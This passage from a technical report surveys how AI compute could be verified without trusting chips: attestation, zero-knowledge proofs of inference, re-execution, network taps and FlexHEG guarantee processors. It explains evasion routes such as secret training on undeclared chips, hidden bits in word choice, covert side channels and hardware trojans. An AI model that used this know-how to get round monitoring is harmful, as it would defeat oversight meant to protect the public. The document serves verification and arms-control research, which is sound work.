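
The owner can count the memory blocks in the photograph to rule out an extra block that isn't in the published design, as bunniestudios explains. Malicious code could hide in such a block while she wiped or hashed all the memory she knew about. The photograph therefore helps her check the device's state as well as its manufacture.

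Huang also gives a reason so few security chips are open. Banks and governments buy certified chips, and the certifiers score a flaw partly by how hard it is to find and exploit. Publishing the design makes flaws easier to find, so by his account an open chip is likely to get a lower score than a closed chip with the same flaws.

### Who is checking, and whom do they distrust?

Betrusted lets an owner check her own device. She distrusts the factory, the courier and perhaps the designer, but she has no reason to falsify the check. Remote attestation lets an outsider check a device that its owner might want to alter, so the attestation has to work even when the owner tries to defeat it.

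These aims can conflict. Betrusted's owner generates her own keys, which protects her from a factory that keeps copies. But a report signed with one of those keys would show a stranger only that the owner had signed it. The owner can also load any configuration onto the FPGA, including one that reports false hashes. For a stranger to trust the report, the device would need a key that the owner can't extract and that somebody else has certified, which would bring back the central authority that Huang wanted to avoid.

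Caliptra has the opposite weakness. It lets an outsider check what firmware a server started with, but the server's owner has no practical way to check the silicon. A seal applied at the factory can also prevent her from inspecting the device at all, whereas a seal she applies after her own inspection protects her.

Some of Caliptra's developers are trying to reduce the outsider's dependence on the chipmaker. The programme for an October conference (CHIPS Alliance, 2026) included a talk by Google and AMD engineers on letting data-centre operators and their customers install their own identity certificates. In their proposal, the chip would generate a new key and prove that it belonged to a device whose identity and state had already been attested. A customer could then use the new certificate to check later reports without going back to the manufacturer each time, but the first proof would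 still depend on the identity that the manufacturer certified.

### Open designs in locked devices

A device with a published design can also be built to run only firmware its maker has signed. Caliptra's specification requires both the chipmaker and the owner to sign the firmware before a chip will run it. A data-centre operator who finds a bug can fix the source code and publish the fix, but her own chips won't run it until the chipmaker signs it. OSHWA's definition gives her the right to modify the design and make new hardware from it, but not to change the firmware on a chip she has already bought.

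OpenTitan gives owners more control through a feature called ownership transfer, which Google says lets them control their own updates and stop relying on someone else's signature. The "owner" is whoever holds the right keys, who may not be the person who bought the device. Google doesn't specify in its announcement who holds those keys in a Chromebook.

Locks stop a thief or a virus from installing malicious firmware, and an outside Verifier may also want them to stop the owner. But attestation doesn't strictly require locks, only that changes be visible. Caliptra already includes a fingerprint of the owner's key in its certificates, so a Verifier can see whose key authorised the firmware. A chip could let its owner install any firmware, provided its reports always showed what she had installed.

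### The objection that attestation treats owners as attackers

Even visible changes worry some advocates of computer owners' rights. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel and other companies planned to add attestation to ordinary PCs, under the name "trusted computing". Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, gave the classic objection on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. He argued that attestation fails to distinguish between software that protects the owner from attackers and software that protects the computer from its owner.

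One of Schoen's examples was online banking. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by having another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. This trick would fail if the bank could demand an attestation. Schoen feared that companies would use this power to shut out competitors' software or make people watch advertisements. EFF (2004) noted that the industry group's own principles mentioned both the shift in power and the threat to competition.

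Schoen proposed Owner Override, which would let an owner who was physically present at her computer make it sign a false report of her choice. A virus couldn't do this, so the bank could still detect changes that the owner hadn't made. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a Princeton CITP blog post, endorsed the idea because it kept most of the security benefits. According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the companies had resisted it. *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby* (Doctorow, 2024) makes the same underlying complaint about newer systems.

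The developers replied that attestation was voluntary, because owners could switch the chip off or decline to send a report. Schoen answered that this choice means little if the owners' banks, their employers and the websites they use all require a report. He was right, at least where a few large companies can set the terms.

A better reply starts from Schoen's concession that, with Owner Override, nobody could safely send data to a computer whose owner they distrusted. He accepted this because it had always been true of PCs, and the main losses he listed were protection against cheating in online games and in shared computing projects. But the hospital that rents a server needs the security he was prepared to give up, because the cloud company owns the server and could use an override to sign a false report and read the patients' records. An inspector checking a government's data centre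 would have the same problem.

The objection is therefore much stronger for a personal laptop than for a rented server, where attestation protects the weaker party from the owner. But Schoen's point about pressure still applies to some server owners. A small cloud company may have to run whatever software its largest customers insist on seeing in the attestation report.

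## Can AI workloads be verified without trusting the chips that ran them?

A verifier can already check that a particular model wrote a particular reply without trusting the chip that ran it. Confirming that a data centre did no other work is much harder, and nobody has yet built a full system for it.

Attestation doesn't settle either question, because it covers the software a chip loaded and depends on the maker's honesty and the secrecy of the chip's key. The alternative is to treat the accelerator as untrusted. The Verifier can then check its answers or monitor what goes in and out.

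### Proving which model wrote a reply

A customer who pays for an expensive model can't reliably tell from the replies whether she is getting it. The service might send her questions to a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, could let her check. The provider would prove that it knows a set of weights matching a published fingerprint, and that running the model with those weights on her prompt gives the reply she received, while keeping the weights secret.

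Checking such a proof takes far less work than running the model. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time, and a classic method for checking it shows how this is possible. Suppose someone claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives P. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with P times r. If any entry in P is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this takes about 75 million multiplications, while recomputing the product would take 125 billion.

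The Prover must fix P before it sees r, or it could construct a wrong P that passes. Modern proof systems therefore make the Prover hash the numbers in its computation first, then derive the random choices from the hash. If the Prover later changes a number, the random choices change too. The Prover also adds random noise to whatever it discloses, so its answers reveal nothing about the weights.

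In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists authors from Anthropic, the universities EPFL and MIT, the blockchain company StarkWare, and elsewhere. They tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). FlashProve is fast partly because it does work only for those active parameters.

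According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a single Nvidia H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. The provider must first compute the model's fingerprint, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

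Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only previous system to prove Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, the same job takes nine seconds, but that rate depends on proving 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a rate of 17 tokens a second for a single request, so a customer who wanted one proof immediately would wait about a minute for 1,000 tokens.

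Proofs still take so much computation that few providers would prove every reply. Making one took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to process the same text. But if customers could request proofs for one in a thousand replies after receiving them, the proofs would add only 7 to 10% to the provider's GPU time. The provider wouldn't know in advance which replies it would need to prove, so it would have to use the right model for all of them.

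Outside evaluators could also use proofs to confirm that the public gets the same model they tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It adds that developers would benefit too, because the proofs would help them notice if an insider tampered with a model.

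### What a proof of inference leaves out

FlashProve calculates with whole numbers, while AI companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds during the calculation. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number version of Maverick, and none matched that version's top choice at every position. A provider that wanted exact proofs would therefore have to serve the whole-number version. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some deviations, but a pass under that setting doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

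Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits from the technical report. FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many real conversations. The model must generate text without the randomness that most services add. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time needed to produce the proof might leak information about the weights.

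A proof may also cover only part of a reply. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although checking all of them made no measurable difference in speed. And the customer has to get the model's fingerprint from someone she trusts. Otherwise a dishonest service could give her the cheap model's fingerprint under the expensive model's name.

The checking program could have bugs too. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A slow checker written in Lean agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Bugs in the proof-generating program matter less to the customer because they couldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, though they could leak the provider's weights or produce proofs that fail.

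For AI governance, the most serious limit is that a proof links one reply to one model and doesn't rule out other computation. Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. But a company with 100,000 accelerators could serve its customers with 60,000, supply a valid proof for every reply, and secretly train a new model on the other 40,000. The proofs also don't show which chips ran the model, since they would be equally valid if other chips had run it. The regulator would need another way to account for the remaining chips.

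Proofs of training are less developed than proofs of inference. Zero-knowledge systems have mostly covered inference or light fine-tuning. A developer might accept a proof that adds a few per cent to the cost of a large training run, but not one that raises it to 70 times as much.

### Running a sample again

A cheaper approach is to repeat some of the work. The Prover hashes its records of prompts, replies and settings, and gives the hashes to the Verifier, who later picks some of the records at random. The Prover has to supply those records. The Verifier checks them against the hashes and runs the model on them again, using a computer she trusts. The Prover handed over the hashes before it knew which records she would pick, so it can't replace the incriminating ones.

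The statistics are the same as for inspectors who destroy a sample of chips, but re-running a reply destroys nothing, so the Verifier can run many more checks. If n random checks all pass, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the records are false, however large the data centre is. For 10,000 checks, that limit is about 0.03%.

Sampling also makes cryptographic proofs practical. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. Its calculation uses zkLLM, an older proof system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 2,048-token run of a model much smaller than Maverick. A hundred GPUs could make about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to limit undetected cheating to 0.028% of requests. One H100 running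 FlashProve could make more than 9,000 a day, though each would cover half as much text.

In a fleet that size, a limit of 0.028% still allows nearly 5 million requests a day. A secret training run that needed a tenth of the fleet would exceed the limit, but someone could easily get a banned model's help with a few hundred cyberattacks without exceeding it.

Re-execution has its own problem because two honest runs may not match. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the 1 is too small to register. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1. An accelerator adds enormous quantities of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The differences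 are usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change as well.

The Verifier can deal with this by setting a tolerance. She feeds the claimed reply back into the model, so that one changed word doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison, and measures how well each word fits the model's own predictions. To set the tolerance, she first measures how much honest runs differ on various hardware and tries some dishonest runs, for example with a more heavily compressed version of the model. She then picks a tolerance that passes nearly all the honest runs and as few of the dishonest ones as possible. Cankaya cites DiFR, a method that can detect extra compression by replaying text in this way.

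A strict tolerance produces false alarms. At 10,000 checks a day, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would mean about one mistaken accusation a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the Verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but that deterrence would weaken if a cheater could pass off real violations as faults. A loose tolerance lets the Prover smuggle out information through its choice of words. If two words would both pass at one position in every hundred, a 1,000-word reply could carry ten hidden bits.

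Cankaya prefers to reproduce each run exactly. The Prover records everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the weights, the software and how the work was divided between chips. During inference, only the number of requests in each batch changes, so the Prover has to keep recording only that number. The Verifier's computer can then imitate the original order of addition, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

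In principle, a Verifier could re-run training too. Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so she could start from one checkpoint and check whether the declared training steps lead to the next. But for a large model, she might need most of a data centre. Verification would be easier if the developer trained the model on separate groups of chips that exchanged results only occasionally, because the Verifier could then re-run just one group's share.

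Re-execution also needs the model's weights and the users' prompts, which a Prover won't give to a rival. Like cryptographic proof, it can't detect undeclared work, because the Verifier can re-run only work the Prover has declared.

### Watching the data centre from outside

The Verifier can look for undeclared work by monitoring the data centre's network connections with network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. The simplest kind of optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes to a second device. Cankaya proposes that this device hash the traffic and send the Verifier only the hashes. The Prover would then have to account for all the traffic. If the Prover claimed that some of the data was replies to certain prompts, re-running those prompts should reproduce it.

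Taps suit inference better than training. A few hundred accelerators can run a model while exchanging little more than text with the outside, so the Verifier can tap the relatively slow links around the group. Accelerators training a model may exchange huge amounts of data across the whole cluster. She would have to draw her boundary around the entire cluster or tap much faster links, and engineers are still working out whether they can do that cheaply.

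A tap doesn't detect work that stays inside the boundary. A dishonest Prover could run a secret job there and get the results out by radio, sound or electrical signals in the power lines. Cankaya suggests using filters, enclosures and jamming to keep such channels below about a kilobit per second, because blocking them completely is much harder. At that speed, it would take 50 years to smuggle out a model the size of Maverick, which is about 200 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. But a kilobit per second is about 125 characters of text per second, faster than anyone can read. The limit would make a large secret operation pointless, but it wouldn't stop someone from asking a hidden model a few important questions.

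The Verifier could also check that the machines have no spare memory for a hidden model. She fills their memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. A machine that had deleted some of the data to make room would fail, and one that fetched the missing piece from elsewhere would answer slightly late. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, so she could do it only occasionally. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

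Power meters are simpler and give much less information. In training, many chips compute and exchange results in step, which tends to produce a regular pattern of power use, whereas power use for inference depends more on customer demand. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li with Anthropic's Claude, that used readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to classify workloads as training or inference and judge the size of the model. Some of these readings normally come from the accelerator, so a Verifier who distrusted it would have to do without them. The Prover could also run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern. Meters are most useful when the Prover claims that its chips are switched off, because the Prover could hide their use only by tampering with the meter or finding another source of power.

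### A system without shared chips

Cankaya combines taps and re-execution in a design for two rival governments that each assume the other would sabotage any chip it supplied. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore lets each government use its own chips and has the two sides check each other's output.

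The Verifier supplies the tap, and the Prover fears that it will leak secrets. A splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the Prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap could still leak a message through the precise timing or wavelength of its light, so the Prover removes any such message by receiving the signal and resending it with its own laser. Because the Prover could alter the hashes in this step, another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the Verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

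Audits take place in a sealed environment inside the Prover's data centre, so the weights and prompts never leave the building. The Verifier uses a one-way link to send in the hashes she wants to check, and the Prover supplies the corresponding records. At least three separate sets of computers receive the same data, including one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each set re-runs the work and checks whether it broke the rules, and a verdict leaves the environment only if their results match.

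Even the accelerators that repeat the work don't have to be trusted. A small trusted device can give an ordinary accelerator the declared inputs but withhold the Prover's claimed output. Without that output, the accelerator can't easily fake a match. There may be a loophole, because the Prover supplies the inputs and could try to hide the claimed output in them for a sabotaged accelerator to extract.

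Cankaya's design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' electronics connect only through optical parts. A regulator could use the same arrangement to check a company without learning its trade secrets.

The design relies heavily on guards and inspectors to make sure nobody rewires it. It also puts the Verifier's computers in contact with the Prover's weights, so even a small leak could be serious. One of those computers could leak one bit of information by deliberately disagreeing with the others and blocking a verdict, and the two governments would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Many of the parts are already on sale, but nobody has assembled the whole system or paid skilled attackers to try to break it. Cankaya presents it as a draft and asks experts to find the mistakes.

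### What the Verifier still has to trust

| Method | What it establishes | What the Verifier still trusts | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | A model with a known fingerprint produced the checked tokens | The cryptography, the checking program and computer, and the source of the fingerprint | 70 to 95 times normal GPU time for each reply proved | Working prototype, tested on one model and short texts |
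| Re-execution | Declared work gives the declared result | The device that compares the results | About one extra run per record, or more with emulation | Exact replay shown on a small model |
| Network taps | With re-execution, that traffic came from declared work | Her tap, the inspectors and the barriers against hidden channels | Cankaya's target for the whole system is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware | Ordinary taps are on sale, but a full treaty version doesn't exist |
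| Power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | The meter and whoever installed it | Probably low | Early demonstrations |

With each method, the Verifier must still trust some device, but it can be much simpler than an AI accelerator. To check a FlashProve proof, she needs only an ordinary processor and software. The check takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so an open processor a hundred times slower would need about 35 minutes, assuming it had enough memory. She could also run the check on several computers from different manufacturers and compare the answers.

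Cankaya wants the taps to be fixed circuits with no software. TrustGuard, a research project that the working paper cites, shows how small a checking device can be. It places a separate chip, called a sentry, between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry checks the processor's calculations before releasing any results. The prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make formal verification practical.

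Engineers could publish all the code for a device of that size and let outsiders try to prove that it does what it should. They could load the design onto an FPGA, or have it made on an older production line, where inspectors can compare sample chips with the layout. Inspectors can't yet do that for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors. The optical parts are even easier to inspect, since an inspector can examine a fused-glass splitter under a microscope and send a few random samples to a laboratory.

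Some of these devices are complicated. A tap, for example, needs a receiver with a sophisticated signal processor to read data from a fast optical cable. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust the processor. The Prover can check what the Verifier's tap sends without trusting the tap's receiver, but the Verifier still has to rely on that receiver to record the traffic correctly.

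## How have AI safety proposals used the two ideas?

AI safety researchers have mostly wanted open hardware so that parties who distrust each other can check a chip's design for back doors. Those parties need other measures, such as inspectors, duplicate chips or supervision of the factory, to show that the manufactured chips match the design. Early proposals said little about manufacturing, while later ones treat it as a separate and harder problem.

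### Secure enclaves and logging firmware

Brundage and colleagues mentioned open hardware in only one sentence of their 2020 paper. They wanted AI developers to be able to back up their promises about privacy and security, and saw secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments) as one way to do it. An enclave's security depends on assumptions about the chip's layout and low-level software, and researchers had already shown some of those assumptions to be false. Brundage and colleagues suggested that publishing enclave designs could speed up the analysis of such security claims. This could help establish whether a design is sound, but they didn't suggest that it would help anyone check a finished chip.

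Brundage and colleagues were mainly concerned that AI accelerators had no enclaves. Training a small image model in an enclave on an ordinary processor took only about 5% longer than training it outside one. But the largest models needed specialised chips, and each new generation might need its own security design. The researchers particularly wanted a guarantee that a model would never leave a given chip. Nvidia has since added confidential computing to its accelerators, but the design is closed.

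One proposal is to measure how much computing power each project uses. An auditor who knew a company's total computing power could then ask what the rest was being used for. This is an early version of a workload claim, and it doesn't depend on open hardware.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses these ideas in a plan for verifying training runs. At random moments, an AI chip's firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep records of the training data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the developer for the training records that explain them. To check that the records were genuine, the inspectors would re-run parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted.

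The sample can be fairly small because a large training run uses so many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, and each stores a hash about once every ten days. By Shavit's formula, inspectors who examined about 770 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

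The plan works only if the chips' logs are accurate. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, so his plan also has inspectors look for signs of tampering. He expects most physical attacks to leave damage that is almost impossible to hide. But a trojan added at the factory would leave no such damage.

Shavit proposes that chip designers use open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that distrustful Verifiers can "confirm there are no backdoors" in the design. This helps show that the design is sound, but only for the root of trust, not the rest of the accelerator. It doesn't show that the manufactured chip matches the design, since a dishonest factory could still add a gate to the published circuit, as Yang and colleagues did with the OR1200.

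Shavit warns that a powerful government could use a supply-chain attack to disable the logging without being detected. He calls open roots of trust a useful step towards trusting the chips, but considers a full solution to such attacks outside the paper's scope. In a footnote, he adds that the chipmaker and the Prover might collude to put a back door in the firmware. Reading the root of trust's RTL wouldn't reveal the back door, so the Verifier would also need the firmware's source code.

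### An open processor next to a closed accelerator

Shavit only recommended open hardware, but the next major proposal, FlexHEG, depends on it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, which grew out of a concept by David Dalrymple, who worked at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, published in April 2025.

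In the basic design, each accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the accelerator pass through this second chip, which can record, encrypt or block them. The accelerator's design can therefore stay secret, and only the guarantee processor has to be open. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that such a chip can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets.

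The guarantee processor is meant to support workload claims. For example, a treaty might limit the number of operations used to train a model. Each guarantee processor would sign a receipt for the work its accelerator did and pass it on with the result. If three accelerators contributed two, three and four units of computation, the next receipt would record a total of nine. At the end, the developer could give inspectors a receipt showing only that training the model took fewer than 20 units.

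Receipts could also help to show that a developer did not carry out a secret training run. The developer would add up the receipts for all its chips and show that they accounted for the data centre's full capacity. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this "compute accounting" in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. FlashProve's proofs can't rule out such a run. Compute accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so the proposal also needs a register of chips and a search for secret data centres.

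The accelerator is a closed chip and might send false reports, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor check it by repeating a random selection of its calculations. They would like the processor to be as fast as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, though they think a slower chip might be enough. In their preferred version, the processor would also sit in the server's network card and handle encryption at 800 billion bits per second.

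Chips from older production lines are easier to inspect, but those lines might not be able to make a chip this fast at a reasonable size and power consumption. The designers may therefore have to choose between a guarantee processor that can check more of the accelerator's work and one that outsiders can inspect more easily.

### Tamper evidence and tamper response

If the owner could open the enclosure, he could disconnect the guarantee processor or steal its keys. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see afterwards that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attack as it happens and reacts before the attacker reaches the chips. For example, a fine wire mesh in the walls changes its electrical resistance if someone drills through it, and a battery keeps the sensors running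 when the power is off.

Tamper evidence is enough if a developer only needs to prove what its chips have already done, because a broken seal would expose cheating. It isn't enough to enforce promises about the future, because a government that has promised never to train a certain kind of model could leave the treaty and break every seal openly. To hold it to its promise, the enclosures would have to disable the chips permanently before anyone could remove the rules restricting their use.

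Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable an accelerator. Engineers could add a capacitor to existing products to send a destructive surge of voltage through the accelerator. The accelerator could instead contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, and stop working once enough of them had closed. This would be harder to undo, but the accelerator's designer would have to build it in. A more experimental option is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy it.

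With any of these, a false alarm would destroy a working accelerator. An attacker who learned to set off false alarms remotely could ruin a whole data centre. The 2025 overview therefore proposes keeping the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

The enclosure also makes the chip harder to cool. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of copper would run 42°C hotter than the outside of its enclosure. The same calculation gives a difference of 73°C for a 1,200-watt chip, the wattage that the 2025 report uses for Nvidia's B200. Cooling liquid may have to pass through the enclosure's walls, which would give an attacker more places to try to break in.

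The best existing enclosures protect small encryption devices. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the top rating under a US government standard. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though someone broke an older IBM one. In 2024 the FlexHEG team thought it unclear whether a government could defeat such enclosures. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought governments probably could, at an unknown cost per device, so they also want random inspections.

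These products are also far from open. Their makers publish little about how the defences work, because secrecy is common in physical security. A rival government would find it hard to trust a FlexHEG enclosure with a secret design, but publishing the design would let attackers study it.

### Who can change the rules?

The "flexible" in FlexHEG means that the rules can change after the chips are in use. In Shavit's plan, the chipmaker signs the firmware. FlexHEG would instead require signatures from a minimum number of approved parties, such as governments. If at least four of five governments had to sign, any two could block a new rule by refusing.

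Owners might avoid a stricter rule by never installing the firmware update. The 2024 report therefore suggests that each chip should need a new licence every few months. The licence would state the oldest firmware version the chip may run, and if it expired, the guarantee processor would stop the accelerator. The licence could be delivered by any route, so even a data centre with no internet connection could use the system.

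But if licences required the same four signatures, two governments could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Majorities could also keep tightening the rules. To limit both dangers, the report suggests letting any chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many accelerators can work together. Guarantee processors could enforce that limit by encrypting data so that only a small group of chips could read it.

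Openness helps with firmware updates in a way it can't with silicon, because the owner can read the new source code and compile it herself.

Neither openness nor the signatures would stop the approvers from agreeing on something the owner strongly opposes. The approvers could also use an update to change who gets a vote. Dalrymple's original idea was more protective of owners, according to an appendix to Petrie and colleagues' 2025 overview. It was meant to assure owners that the device would never report to anyone and that no future update could change that. It was also meant to assure the governing authority that every device would enforce the agreed rules, which everyone could see, so the authority wouldn't need to know who owned a device or where it was.

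Dalrymple and his co-authors concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. A chip can't detect whether someone looking for flaws in a program wants to repair or exploit them, so some rules need human judgement and some information has to leave the device. Because the enclosures won't be perfect, inspectors have to visit the chips and so need to know where they are. Engineers could forbid future updates from "phoning home" only by defining the term precisely in firmware that nobody could ever correct.

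The 2025 reports therefore allow a weaker arrangement in which the owner chooses to send a minimal report. The chip wouldn't force her to send it, though a government still could. The team thinks using FlexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates, best keeps the spirit of the original idea. This protects the owner better, but it gives the authority evidence of violations instead of a device that prevents them.

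### Three ways to trust the guarantee processor

The FlexHEG proposal sometimes implies that openness itself provides trust. Petrie and Aarne's introduction describes a trustworthy system as one that is "open source and auditable to provide confidence that it does not contain backdoors". "Auditable" could mean that someone can read the design files or that someone can check the device. The difference matters for a chip because reading the design files doesn't show whether the chip was built to match them.

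Their detailed list of 25 design goals is more careful. Two of the goals rule out back doors for surveillance or control, which would harm the owner, and deliberate flaws that would let insiders escape the rules, which would harm everyone else. Verification by third parties is rightly a separate goal, because a chip could be free of back doors without giving a rival government any way to confirm it. Openness is one of the means of reaching the 25 goals and is not itself on the list.

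The Ritual employee made a similar distinction in his forum post, where he didn't accept Microsoft's published source code as a substitute for a reproducible build.

The 2024 and 2025 FlexHEG reports both suggest three ways to gain confidence in the guarantee processor. The most direct is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Publishing the design helps people check that it is sound, and the scans help them check that the manufactured chips match it.

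*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing about one finished device in 1,000 for tampering. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a trojan with a rare trigger could pass every test except a detailed image of the chip.

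Aarne and Petrie consider such imaging one of the more expensive steps, and suggest that inspectors might do it for only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of those devices, the chance of photographing an altered chip would fall from 63% to about 10%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that an attacker who wants to steal a powerful model might need to compromise only one device.

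The report's proposal therefore relies heavily on supervising the factory. Production machines could be locked to the approved design until an international representative authorised a change. Each group of countries could keep someone on site, and different laboratories could test chips assigned to them at random. An attacker would have to get past several of these safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to the weakness of sampling, but most of the evidence that the manufactured chips match the design would then come from watching people and machines, and relatively little from the published design.

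The second option is to use an FPGA, largely for the same reasons Huang used one in Betrusted. An FPGA's regular structure may also make it easier to inspect. But FPGAs are usually slower than custom chips, and a guarantee processor has to handle far more data than Betrusted, a pocket device for private messages.

The third option is to buy processors from three manufacturers, give them the same instructions and use the majority answer. If one contains a trojan that changes its answers, the other two outvote it. Users would not need to compare any of the chips with its layout, and the designs could be closed as long as they followed the same specification. Users would instead have to trust that no two manufacturers were colluding.

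Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each supplies one processor and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc could deceive the other with a false report. But either could stop the accelerator by making its processor give a different output, which a single faulty chip couldn't do in a group of three. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplicating the security parts might raise the extra cost of each accelerator from about 5% to 10%, which they think would be acceptable.

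Voting has two other weaknesses. Both sides still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which the report suggests protecting with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Voting also detects only wrong answers, so it could miss a processor that gave the right answer every time but leaked the model's weights through its power consumption.

Publishing a design may not be enough to show that it is sound, even though this is the claim that openness supports best. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. The algorithm was public, but many people suspect that the National Security Agency deliberately put a subtle weakness in it. A government that remembers this case might not be satisfied with being allowed to read the other side's design.

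As a remedy, they suggest that the designers explain every choice to experts from the other side, who can object to any that seem to lack a good reason. The most suspicious governments might insist on designing the system together from the start. This matters more for the enclosure than for the processor, because engineers can prove properties of a logic circuit but have no comparable way to prove that a box is tamper-proof.

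### When the designer is a suspect

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and place FlexHEG in the layer that intercepts data travelling between chips. Another layer uses security features inside the accelerators, which would give the Verifier the most detailed view of the accelerators' work. But this layer depends on the companies that design and make accelerators, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems.

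A Verifier who distrusts the designer can't accept any of the assumptions behind an attestation report, so she needs separate evidence about the design, the manufactured chip, the keys and the reference values.

Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for the accelerator's security features, including the circuit that ensures the accelerator starts only with signed firmware. This would help with design soundness. They list checking whether a scanned chip layout matches the code that describes the hardware as a separate problem, so they apparently don't expect open designs to solve it. They also list getting chipmakers to adopt the open designs.

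Matching the chip to its design is harder here than in Puschner and colleagues' contest, because an inspector who had only the RTL would have to trace the circuit from the scans and then show that it behaved as the RTL specified. Confidential access to the layout would make her task easier.

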